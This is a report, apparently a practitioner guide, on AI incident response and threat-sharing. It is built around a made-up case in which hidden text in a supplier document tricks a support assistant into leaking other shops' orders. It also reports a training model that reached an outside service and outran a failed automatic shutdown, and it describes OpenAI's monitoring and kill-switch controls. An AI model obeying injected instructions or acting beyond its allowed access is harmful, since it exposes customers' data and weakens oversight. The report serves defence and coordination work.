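OpenAI stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack on July 25. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, also announced a two-week pause in some training and a new rule for serious alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

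The rule soon ran into trouble. In September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot service. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The automatic shutdown failed, staff were unsure whether to stop the run, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

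On November 9, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. Each job gets an identification number and sends it with every request to a model. The software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has ended the job. The software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests, so stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that all requests stop if Control Room fails. Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, while the systems that serve customers have their own controls.

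The 35 seconds start when a person or the monitor gives the order. In September, an automatic order would have ended the run after about 16 minutes, but a faster switch wouldn't have helped staff who were unsure whether to use it. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible, though the staff who received the June alert decided not to stop the test.

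OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. At the same rate, the invented firm would pay about $2,000 a day on top of the $10,000 it spends on requests. It can get much of the benefit for less by building a small version of Control Room, with a switch for each tool at each shop. The code that runs the tools would check the switch before every call. If the switches stopped working, the assistant would lose its tools but could still answer general questions.

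### The steps of a response

1. Confirm the incident. The engineer on call reads the flagged conversations and checks the tool calls. If 30 minutes pass without a clear answer, the firm should treat the alert as real. Turning off order lookups at one shop for half an hour affects about 50 requests, so a false alarm costs little.
2. Contain it with the smallest change that is sure to stop the harm. If a thief has a key, revoke it. If hidden text is misleading the assistant, turn off the tool it is misusing. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an "incident commander" decides whether to take a model offline. At a small firm at night, that has to be the engineer on call.
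3. Preserve the evidence. Staff should copy the logs, the suspicious document, the system instructions and the configuration before anyone deletes or rebuilds anything. CoSAI recommends making these copies before containment, but turning off a tool destroys nothing, so that step shouldn't wait.
4. Notify the people who can limit the harm, starting with the affected shops and the model provider. An early notice should list what the firm doesn't know yet. Later sections cover how to pass on technical details and when the law requires a report.
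5. Repair the cause, and replace any credentials the attacker could have seen.
6. Test the repair by repeating the attack, then check that ordinary conversations still work.
7. Restore the service in stages, and watch it more closely than usual for several days.

Investigators may also need AI to read the logs. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried models from commercial providers, but their filters blocked the work because the logs contained many real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own servers, so the stolen credentials in the logs also stayed within the company. The invented firm may not have the hardware for this, but it could sign a contract in advance with an incident-response company that does.

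### When there is no patch

An engineer can fix a bug in the order lookup by correcting the code, but a model that follows hidden instructions has no faulty line to correct. The firm can't retrain a model it rents, and the provider's next version may take months and may still have the same weakness. CoSAI suggests going back to an earlier model, but the provider may have withdrawn it, and an older model may be easier to fool.

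The firm can change its system instructions or its filter in minutes, but all 200 shops rely on both. If it tells the assistant to ignore any instructions in documents, the assistant may ignore the shops' returns policies, which consist mostly of instructions. The firm should keep a few hundred ordinary conversations, with the names removed, and rerun them after every such change to see what has broken.

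Testing the repair is harder too. Even if the attack fails 300 times in a row, it might still work about 1% of the time, so the firm should make the lasting repair in ordinary code, such as the check on who owns an order. It should also delete the hidden text from saved conversations and any memory the assistant keeps, or the model may read it again after the repair.

### The published frameworks

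CoSAI's framework is the most useful one for the firm because its advice depends on the type of system. It recommends quarantining the source for a system that retrieves documents, and disabling tools for an agent. The refund assistant may need both.

The framework builds on NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61 Revision 3, which applies to any computer system and organizes the work under six functions, from "Govern" to "Recover". CISA's AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook covers how AI developers, providers and users work together during an incident. It can help the firm decide whom to call, but not which tool to turn off. The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA suit developers like OpenAI rather than the firm.

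CoSAI's sample procedure for prompt injection needs some additions. It scans for known attack wording and ends if it finds none, so an attack with new wording could get through. If it finds an instruction in a retrieved document, it filters or re-checks the document, alerts the security team and records the incident. It also has no step for finding out which other conversations used the document or whose data leaked.

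CoSAI also recommends a practice exercise every quarter and a review within two weeks of resolving an incident. The firm could use the following case for its first exercise.

### A leak at the invented firm, hour by hour

Suppose a lamp shop uploads a supplier's warranty document for the assistant to read. Hidden text in the document instructs the assistant to treat anyone who gives a certain phrase as staff. The night before, an engineer released a new order lookup that skips the ownership check for staff and relies on the assistant to decide who is staff. An attacker gives the phrase in the lamp shop's help window and requests other shops' orders at a rate of 400 an hour. Each shop has 1,000 recent orders, and the attacker starts with the kettle shop's.

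| Time | What happens | Orders exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The attacker gets the first kettle-shop order. An alert goes to a shared inbox instead of a phone. | 1 |
| 10:00 | An engineer reads the alert, assumes a colleague is testing something, and closes it. | 400 |
| 11:00 | A second alert shows the lamp shop's traffic at about five times its usual level. The engineer reads three conversations and confirms the leak. | 800 |
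| 12:00 | After an hour spent looking for a manager to approve it, the engineer turns off order lookups at every shop. | 1,200 |
| 13:00 | Staff copy the logs, the document and the configuration history, and suspend automatic deletion. | 1,200 |
| 14:00 | A search of the logs finds 1,000 exposed orders from the kettle shop and 200 from a bookshop. The firm calls both shops, the lamp shop and the model provider. | 1,200 |
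| 15:00 | Engineers restore the old ownership check, remove the document and search other shops' documents for similar text. | 1,200 |
| 16:00 | They repeat the attack 300 times and run the saved ordinary conversations. | 1,200 |
| 17:00 | They turn lookups back on at ten shops and watch the results. | 1,200 |
| 18:00 | Lookups return everywhere except the lamp shop, where staff are still reviewing the other documents. | 1,200 |

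The engineer confirmed the leak at 11:00. During the search for a manager, the leak exposed another 400 orders, including the first ones from the bookshop. The cap of 10,000 requests per shop per day wouldn't have helped, because the lamp shop's traffic would not have reached it before midnight.

If the attacker had kept the same pace, the harm would have depended on when the lookups stopped:

| Lookups stop after | Orders exposed | Shops affected |
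|---|---|---|
| The first mismatch, automatically | 1 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 200 | 1 |
| 3 hours | 1,200 | 2 |
| 24 hours | 9,600 | 10 |
| 8 days, about as long as OpenAI took to get its July 19 alert | 76,800 | 77 |

The delay also made the response more disruptive. At 09:00 the firm could have turned off lookups only for the lamp shop, which handles about 100 requests an hour. By noon nobody knew how far the problem had spread, so the engineer turned lookups off everywhere. Over the next six hours, the assistant handled roughly 125,000 requests, nearly all without access to order records.

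Scammers could still use the stolen orders after the lookups stopped. With a shopper's name, address and purchases, a scammer can make a convincing call about a refund for a broken kettle. The firm could have called the kettle shop at 11:00, before it knew how many orders had leaked, which would have given the shop three more hours to warn its customers.

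## Deciding what to share and putting it in usable form

After the lamp-shop incident, the invented firm has information that other companies could use: the attacker's network address, a document with hidden instructions, details of a mistake in its own code, and a record of an engineer closing an alert too soon. Different people need each of these. Other vendors can use the address, but only for a few days. Publishing the coding mistake before engineers repaired it would have been dangerous.

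### Sorting what the firm learned

| What the firm learned | Who can use it | How soon it loses value | Harm that release could do | Who should get it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A practice, such as checking who owns an order in ordinary code | Any deployer | Years | Very little | The public |
| An indicator, such as the attacker's address | Companies the same attacker may target | Days for an address, months for a malicious file | Shows the attacker what defenders have noticed | Other vendors, in confidence |
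| An attack technique, such as hiding a false staff rule in a document | Anyone whose model reads outside documents | Months or years | Others may copy it | Other vendors, then the public |
| An unrepaired flaw | Whoever can repair it | When everyone affected has the repair | Attackers can use it at once | Only the company that can repair it |
| An account of the incident | The affected shops, then other companies | Hours as a warning, years as a lesson | Identifies customers and exposes the firm to lawsuits | The affected shops |

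The lifetimes are rough estimates. One incident can produce all five kinds of information, so the firm should split its notes into separate items and take each through the same steps:

1. Decide who could act on the item and what they would do. If nobody outside the firm could do anything with it, keep it internal.
2. Consider what an attacker could do with it. If an attacker could use it today, share it only with the company that can stop the attack.
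3. Remove whatever the recipient doesn't need, starting with shoppers' data and the shops' names.
4. Add an expiry date and a label showing who may see it. Addresses change hands, so a permanent block may eventually shut out an honest customer.
5. Send urgent items without waiting for the rest.

### Labels that limit who sees a warning

Companies mark shared warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). FIRST (2022), the international association of incident-response teams, maintains it and recognizes four labels. One of them, AMBER, has a stricter version:

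- TLP:RED is only for the people who received it directly.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT may go to others in the recipient's organization who need it.
- TLP:AMBER may also go to the recipient's customers who need it.
- TLP:GREEN may go to the recipient's wider community, such as other security teams, but not to the public.
- TLP:CLEAR may go to anyone.

The Dutch NCSC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* says the sender should put the label where nobody can miss it, such as in the subject line of an email or the header of a document. According to CISA, many companies already used the STRICT restriction informally before FIRST made it official in 2022.

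For the lamp-shop incident, the firm should use ordinary AMBER, because other shops may have uploaded the same warranty document to assistants from rival vendors, and those vendors would have to warn them. The warning could then reach shops that are choosing between the firm and its rivals, so it mustn't identify the firm's customers. The label doesn't encrypt anything or create a legal duty, so the firm should also leave out anything that would seriously harm it if leaked.

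### A format that software can read

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for threat information. With it, a recipient's security software can load a warning directly, without anyone retyping it. The firm could describe the attacker's address like this, leaving out the identifiers and creation dates that STIX also requires:

```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "name": "Bulk lookup of other customers' orders",
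  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.7']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-08T09:00:00Z"
}
```

A recipient's software can watch for the address for a week and then stop. Other STIX entries can link the address to an attack technique or let a recipient report that it saw the address too.

STIX has standard descriptions for addresses, domains, files and emails, but not for prompts. The firm would have to describe a suspicious prompt in plain text or in a separate rule language, and some recipients' software won't be able to use that description.

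### Why exact prompts make poor indicators

An attacker can reword a prompt in many ways. If a hidden instruction has ten phrases and the attacker knows three ways to write each one, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, and a filter that looks for one exact text will miss the other 59,048.

Exact text can also be risky to share. A shopper's message may contain a name or an order number. The lamp-shop attacker's phrase is riskier because it might work at any other shop whose assistant has read the same document. If the firm sent the phrase to a hundred companies, one careless employee could give it to someone who would use it.

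A description of the attacker's behavior often works better than the wording of the attack. The attacker requested 400 orders an hour from one help window, while most shoppers ask about one or two. A rule that raises an alert when one visitor requests more than 20 different orders in an hour would catch this attack however it was worded. It would also flag some honest visitors, such as an office manager checking a company's deliveries, so each recipient has to adjust the limit to its own traffic. The public version should leave the limit out.

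Links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, are useful for the same reason. Companies sometimes replace email addresses with hashes before comparing them, but anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches. The firm should treat hashed addresses as personal data and share them only with companies that need them.

The firm can also share a test. It could write a harmless document containing the false claim that anyone who types "blue teapot" is on staff, and plant a fake order belonging to another customer. A recipient loads the document, types the phrase and asks for the order. If the assistant provides the order, it has the same flaw. The test doesn't need the wording that got past the firm's filter, so an attacker would learn much less from it than from the original.

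MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, is developing tests like this with industry partners. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes scripts that simulate prompt injection against a company's chatbot and let the tester choose the model. MITRE plans to release the code publicly.

Exact matching still works for copied files. If the lamp supplier sent the same warranty document to fifty shops, all fifty copies have the same hash, and a vendor can search for that hash without seeing the hidden text. The search will miss copies that someone has edited or saved in another format.

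### MITRE's catalog of attacks

Companies also need common names for attack techniques. Otherwise, one firm may report "document poisoning" and another "hidden instructions" without realizing they mean the same thing. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog, provides these names along with defenses and case studies. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals, such as gaining access to a model. The May 2026 release had 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*.

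ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that testers have used it on a realistic system, and "Realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced these ratings in September 2025, when the catalog had 33 case studies. A small firm can use the ratings to deal with real attacks before laboratory ones. The growth in case studies isn't a count of new attacks, since some of the studies describe tests.

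Mapping several incidents to the catalog can show where they overlap. In early 2026, MITRE did this for incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The team looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers relied on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). Blocking one of these may stop several attacks, including some nobody has tried yet.

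MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. Sixteen organizations contributed to the latest phase of the work, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google weren't among them, although they probably see more attacks on models than anyone else.

### MITRE's incident-sharing scheme

ATLAS is public, but MITRE also runs a confidential scheme, launched in the fall of 2024, for sharing AI incidents, including accidents as well as attacks. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists information worth recording, including the affected model or data, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. MITRE based the scheme's records on STIX, and members receive them with identifying details removed.

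IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) describes this as an exchange in which a company submits an incident and gets membership in return. MITRE (2024) says anyone can submit an incident through the website, but it promises only to consider the submitting organization for membership. The invented firm could therefore submit the lamp-shop incident without knowing whether it would ever see anyone else's.

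MITRE doesn't appear to have published how many incidents it has received or how many organizations have joined. Cunningham and Dotter list the first ATLAS "Rapid Response Report", more than 20 new case studies and at least 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, but they don't say how much came from confidential submissions. The scheme is sensibly designed, but there is little public evidence of its use. Submitting an incident takes the firm a few hours, which seems worth it, but the firm shouldn't rely on the scheme for urgent warnings.

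### Reporting a flaw to the company that can repair it

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to handle a flaw in another company's product. The finder reports the flaw privately, the two sides agree on a timetable, and the finder publishes the details after the repair. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and asks finders to keep quiet while it works on a fix, but its policy doesn't set a deadline for the fix. The reporting firm should propose one when it reports a flaw; 90 days is common for software. A deadline also helps when the recipient doesn't take the report seriously, as happened with the first warning about reusable reasoning records.

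Model flaws fit this process badly. They can rarely be fixed completely, so there may never be a clear moment to publish. The same attack may also work on several providers' models, in which case the finder has to report it to all of them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general technique and the defenses after an agreed period but withhold prompts that still work.

The report may also go to the wrong team. OpenAI's policy covers flaws that threaten the confidentiality of its systems and data but excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behavior, which go through separate channels. A hidden instruction that makes a model leak records could belong in either group. If its provider divides reports this way, the firm should send its test to both channels.

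### Which AI flaws get a CVE number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number, so that suppliers, customers and scanning software can all identify the flaw in the same way. People disagree about when a flaw in an AI system should get a number.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers should almost always go to the software around a model. A model that responds badly to a hostile prompt is still calculating its output as designed, and every model has this weakness to some degree. Users could therefore do little with a CVE number for one model. NVIDIA allows one possible exception for models deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify the bad file and stop using it.

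Prompt injection can still receive a CVE number if it exposes a flaw in a particular product. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software-development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to take the contents of a private issue. GitLab fixed the flaw in new versions, so customers could use the number to look up which versions to replace.

Missing or disputed vulnerability numbers can be costly. Ray, a program for running AI work across many machines, had an interface that didn't check whether callers had permission to use it. People disagreed about whether this was a flaw or a feature, so security scans didn't look for it. Attackers used the interface for seven months to steal data and computing power. Colter and colleagues cite an estimate that the hijacked machines and computing time were worth almost $1 billion.

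Companies also treat hosted services differently. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, since customers have nothing to install. Microsoft and Google have issued "no action" CVE numbers for some cloud flaws, a practice the CVE Board (2024) discussed that December. Microsoft's approach is more useful to a deployer. If the invented firm knew its provider had a data leak between March and May, it could search its logs for those months even though the provider had already fixed the flaw.

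At the same meeting, a board member warned that outside organizations might set the rules for AI flaws if the CVE program didn't. By October 2025, a working group had drafted guidance on prompt injection and on flaws in loading model files, according to the CVE Board (2025). The group agreed with NVIDIA that most problems are in applications. The program doesn't appear to have published the guidance yet.

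AI tools are finding so many flaws in ordinary software that the people who handle reports are struggling to keep up. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants complained of duplicates, false alarms and long AI-written reports. They wanted short reports with enough evidence to reproduce the flaw and, if possible, a proposed fix. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* outlines a trial in which leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find. That may speed up numbering, but it doesn't settle which flaws in the models themselves should get CVE numbers.

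The mistake in the invented firm's order lookup doesn't need a number because no other company runs that code. If the firm had sold the lookup as a plug-in, its customers would need a number to check whether they had the faulty version.

### The questions to answer first

CISA's joint cyber defense group published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. The playbook includes a checklist for companies that voluntarily report an AI incident or flaw. The checklist covers what happened, how the company noticed, which systems the incident affected, what the attacker did and how the company responded. A company in the middle of an incident can't answer all of this well, so it should start with what a recipient needs in order to act:

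- What should we look for? The firm can give the attacker's address and the document's hash by 14:00.
- Are we exposed? Companies are at risk if their assistant reads outside documents and decides who counts as staff.
- What stops it? Turning off order lookups works immediately, and an ownership check in ordinary code is the lasting repair.
- How did you notice? The firm's alert for a lookup that returns another shop's order is something other vendors can copy the same day.

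The attacker's identity can wait, since it rarely changes what a recipient does in the first few hours. The exact number of stolen orders can also wait, unless the recipient is one of the affected shops.

### One incident, three records

| Part of the record | Internal | TLP:AMBER, for exchange members | TLP:CLEAR, for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | The shops' names and all 1,200 order numbers | Two online retailers, about 1,200 orders | Retail customers, with no numbers |
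| Attacker | Address, full conversations and the secret phrase | Address with an expiry date, and the request rate | Removed |
| Document | The whole file and the supplier's name | The file's hash and the kind of document | "A supplier's document" |
| Cause | The code change and who released it | A lookup that relied on the model to decide who was staff | The same |
| Response | Every decision, with names and times | Times without names | The two main delays |
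| Test | The original attack | A harmless version with a fake order | A one-sentence description |
| What a reader can do | Repair the system, help the shops and answer regulators | Search for the file, watch for the address and run the test | Check their own lookup and emergency procedure |

Removing names may not be enough to hide the shops' identities. If the firm lists its customers on its website and only one sells kettles, "a kettle retailer" identifies that shop. The AMBER record therefore describes both shops as online retailers.

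The firm can send the address and the hash at 14:00 and add the rest over the next few days. It should contact the supplier at the same time, because the supplier can warn every shop that received the document. The public record can wait until the affected shops have warned their own customers. It might read:

> TLP:CLEAR. A customer-support assistant gave order records to an outsider. A supplier's document contained hidden text claiming that certain users were staff, and our order lookup relied on the assistant to decide who was staff. An engineer closed the first alert, assuming that a colleague was running a test. We later lost an hour looking for a manager to approve turning lookups off. We recommend checking users' rights in ordinary code and letting the engineer on call turn off a tool without approval. To test your system, you can give the assistant a document that falsely describes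 you as staff, then ask for another customer's order.

The firm's lawyers may want to cut the sentences about the closed alert and the lost hour, but those sentences are worth keeping if the legal risk is acceptable. A vendor that sees only this version can fix its own lookup, but it would need the address or the hash to find out whether the same attacker had already been in its systems.

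## Setting up and running a confidential exchange

The invented firm has prepared a confidential warning about the lamp-shop incident, but it needs a group that will act on it and keep it private. Suppose the firm sets one up with 11 other companies that sell support assistants. They first have to agree on the group's purpose, who can join, what information it will cover and how recipients may use that information. Then they need a secure channel, staff who can act on a warning, a way to give feedback, and a procedure for removing a member.

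The best-known exchange among AI companies is the one the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to in March 2025. Its published rules are a good model for the vendors, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. Older cybersecurity programs suggest that recruiting members is much easier than getting them useful warnings in time.

### Purpose, members and information

The vendors' exchange should aim to ensure that when an attack succeeds against one member's assistant, the others can stop it within a day. This purpose excludes general news, and members can check whether they are achieving it. "Sharing threats to AI" would be a poor purpose because it covers nearly everything and gives nobody a job to do.

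The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define the scope and legal protections of its exchange, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It chose to cover risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum warns that under a vague mandate, members can get too many low-value messages while warnings still fail to reach the people who need them, because nobody has the job of receiving them.

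Before the agreement, the Forum practiced on findings its members were publishing anyway. It briefed members on jailbreaks Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat reports, and notified the researchers who did similar work at other companies. The vendors could start the same way, with a public case such as the LiteLLM theft, and find out who answers messages before they have to share confidential information.

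The members of the Forum's agreement are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A small group of similar companies can build trust more easily, and most warnings will be relevant to most members. But the group leaves out the resellers and deployers that see other parts of an attack. The invented firm can't join, so it can benefit only if its provider is a member and blocks an attacker after a warning from another member.

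The vendors should admit a company only if it has real customers and two existing members will vouch for it. Otherwise an attacker could register a company, claim to sell a support assistant and read every warning.

The Forum's agreement covers three categories of information. The last column shows what the invented firm might contribute to each.

| Category | The Forum's examples | At the invented firm |
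|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | Hidden text that makes an assistant treat a stranger as staff |
| Threats | Possible attackers, methods of attack, indicators | The address of someone testing stolen keys |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons, offensive hacking, models acting autonomously | Nothing, since it doesn't develop models |

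Capabilities are probably the hardest category to share. A company that warns its rivals that a new model can break into well-defended networks also tells them how far its research has got. The vendors can leave this category out and share only the first two.

### What recipients may do with a warning

Members of the Forum may use what they receive in nine ways, all limited to safety and security. Suppose one member discovers a jailbreak that gets past filters on biological weapons and sends it to the others. The examples in the table are illustrative.

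| Permitted use | What a recipient could do with the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the group using it |
| Safe development of models | Generate variations and train its own model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Write a procedure in case the jailbreak turns up in its own traffic |
| Model evaluations | Add it to the attacks it tries on each new model |
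| Safeguards | Retrain its filter on requests |
| Safety research | Study why the jailbreak works |
| Safety guidance | Change its internal rules on what to test before a release |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Raise an alert when an account sends something similar |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check whether its existing products have the same weakness |

The items on the list overlap a good deal, and the list is useful mainly for what it excludes. A recipient can't use the jailbreak in a sales pitch about the other company's unsafe model, or use a report on a rival's capabilities to plan its own products.

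These limits are hard to enforce, because someone who has read how a rival's model fails can't forget it when planning next year's products. The vendors should therefore keep warnings away from sales and product staff. Each company could name three or four people who may read them, and those people would tell engineers only what they need to change.

### The channel, the staff and the way out

The Forum has built legal and technical systems for confidential exchange but hasn't published how they work. The vendors could keep their setup simple, with one machine-readable feed for addresses and file hashes and one encrypted discussion group for everything else. They also need a list of phone numbers, because an attacker who has broken into a member's email could read a warning sent there.

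The exchange will attract thieves if it keeps a library of working attacks. The vendors should delete most items when they expire and, where they can, share harmless tests instead of working prompts.

Warnings should go to people who can act on them, not just forward them. The Forum tries to bring together the teams that build the defenses. At each vendor, at least one person on call should be able to block an address or turn off a tool without asking a manager. In the lamp-shop incident, the invented firm lost an hour because someone had to ask. The exchange also needs a coordinator to remove customers' names, merge duplicates and call members who haven't answered. One person could probably do this part-time for 12 small companies.

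Recipients should reply to each warning within two days, if only by choosing "found it", "not here", "already knew" or "false alarm". Without replies, the sender has little reason to spend an afternoon writing another warning, and the coordinator can't tell which kinds are worth sending.

The Forum hasn't published any rules for removing a member. The vendors should write their own rules before anyone has a grievance. They could suspend a member that leaks a warning or uses one to win a customer, and reconsider a company's membership when another company buys it. A departing member should lose access the day it leaves, delete the shared information it holds and stay bound by the confidentiality terms.

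The people running an exchange shouldn't remove a company merely because it contributes little, since a small vendor may see few attacks. It seems fairer to require replies than contributions.

The coordinator also needs a way to leave one member out of a single message, because an exchange that shares evidence of model copying could one day have a warning about one of its own members.

### What the Forum has disclosed

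The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members shared information in all three categories during the first year, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to prepare test data and advice on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous work. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it didn't describe any.

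In April 2026, news broke that members were also using the Forum to counter distillation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were exchanging information to detect attempts to copy their models. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment. Uncertainty about competition law limited how much the companies shared.

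None of the three published categories mentions distillation. It probably counts as a threat, since that category includes unauthorized access to models. But members also have a stronger commercial interest in distillation than in any other subject, so they have to read an agreement about public safety somewhat broadly to cover it.

The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. It is also exploring exchanges with governments and wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. In June 2026 its director still listed the same six members, and the Forum doesn't appear to have published any results from the trial.

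Outsiders can't check how many warnings members sent, how quickly the others acted, whether all six contributed or whether anyone broke the rules on use. This matters in cases like the flaw in encrypted reasoning records, which affected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The flaw fits the Forum's first category exactly, yet it stayed open for weeks after the first warning. The three companies may never have discussed it, or they may have discussed it and all underestimated it. The public record doesn't show which happened, and an exchange would need different changes in each case.

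There are good reasons to keep the warnings themselves secret. It is harder to see why the Forum couldn't publish how many there were.

### The AI-ISAC, Gold Eagle and a British exchange

Companies in a sector such as banking or water exchange security information through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC. It would be the first for a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and would probably let AI companies share information about threats with one another and brief the government.

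The AI-ISAC doesn't appear to have opened. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. No launch seems to have been announced since. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found some progress on 70 of the plan's 103 recommendations by late August and couldn't verify the other 33 from public information. It doesn't discuss the AI-ISAC.

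Gold Eagle exists but does a different job, serving as a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and the White House launched it on July 14. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it, according to Mondaq. They collect reports, remove duplicates, confirm the flaws are real and pass them to the companies that can fix them. Companies still report ordinary flaws and active incidents through the older channels.

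If the invented firm used an AI tool to check its gateway software and found a flaw, Gold Eagle could tell the firm whether someone else was already fixing it. Gold Eagle isn't the place to report a stolen key, a jailbreak or the lamp supplier's document.

The White House wouldn't name the companies involved, Gold reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. They include developers of open models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The White House said in late November that Gold Eagle also works to give private companies more access to advanced models, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. The report gives no figures for flaws found or repaired.

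The British government launched the Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership (CISP) in March 2013. Companies needed a sponsor to join, such as a government department or an existing member. Analysts from government and industry studied what members posted. CISP covered all kinds of cyber threats. No country outside the US appears to have an exchange specifically for protecting AI systems, though the voluntary process that CISA (2025) set out in its AI playbook is open to international partners.

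| | Forum agreement | AI-ISAC | Gold Eagle | CISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | March 2025 | Not open, as far as is publicly known | July 2026 | March 2013 |
| Organizer | The developers' own association | US government, with industry | Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon | UK government, with industry |
| Participants | Six large developers | Undecided | AI developers and infrastructure companies, mostly unnamed | UK organizations with a sponsor |
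| Subject | Serious risks from the most advanced models | Threats to AI security | Software flaws found by AI | Cyber threats in general |
| Value to the invented firm | Indirect, through its provider | Unknown | Repairs to software it uses | Ordinary threats, if it operated in the UK |

### New bodies or existing ones

The IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's information sharing and analysis center, thinks the government doesn't need a separate AI-ISAC. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate center for phishing or malware. The IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats and exchanges information with other sectors' centers. The government can already send warnings about AI to these existing centers.

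The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, took a similar position before a House subcommittee. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he recommended adding information about advanced models to the channels companies already use, because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating an institution. The channels he listed include the Forum's agreement, the ISACs, and voluntary arrangements between developers and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

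Both organizations would lose influence to a new center, but their practical point is sound. The AI-ISAC has been in planning for more than a year, and the Forum's members have been exchanging jailbreaks during that time.

The IT-ISAC's comparison with phishing fits attacks that use AI better than attacks on AI systems. A bank that receives a fraudulent email written by a model can get help from the banking center. But a bank's security team may have no use for a warning about reusable reasoning records, which a model provider needs at once. A deployer like the invented firm needs some information about both kinds of attack.

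CNAS (2026) argues for involving the government more closely. It describes a largely automated cyberattack that Anthropic discovered through its own monitoring. In cases like that, a provider may be the first to know about an attack on companies it has no relationship with, so it needs someone who can reach them.

Others want to treat AI as its own sector. A report described in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) recommends that the US designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. This would give AI companies access to federal services and resources, and an ISAC would fit well with this arrangement.

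Officials are aware of the risk of duplication. Andersen said in February that the government wanted to design the AI-ISAC properly so that the industry wouldn't feel the need to create a separate group later, but the largest developers had already been running one for almost a year.

Extending the existing bodies first seems best. The IT-ISAC could set up a group for companies that deploy models, and the Forum could send it warnings with the sensitive details removed. The 12 vendors could then become a working group there and use its staff and legal terms. A new center would be justified if deployers still had nowhere to go after a year or so.

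### CISA's absence from the White House task force

Any arrangement that involves the US government needs an agency to run it, and it is less clear than it used to be which agency that should be. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the government's personnel office, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

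*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA was absent from the task force. A month later, experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

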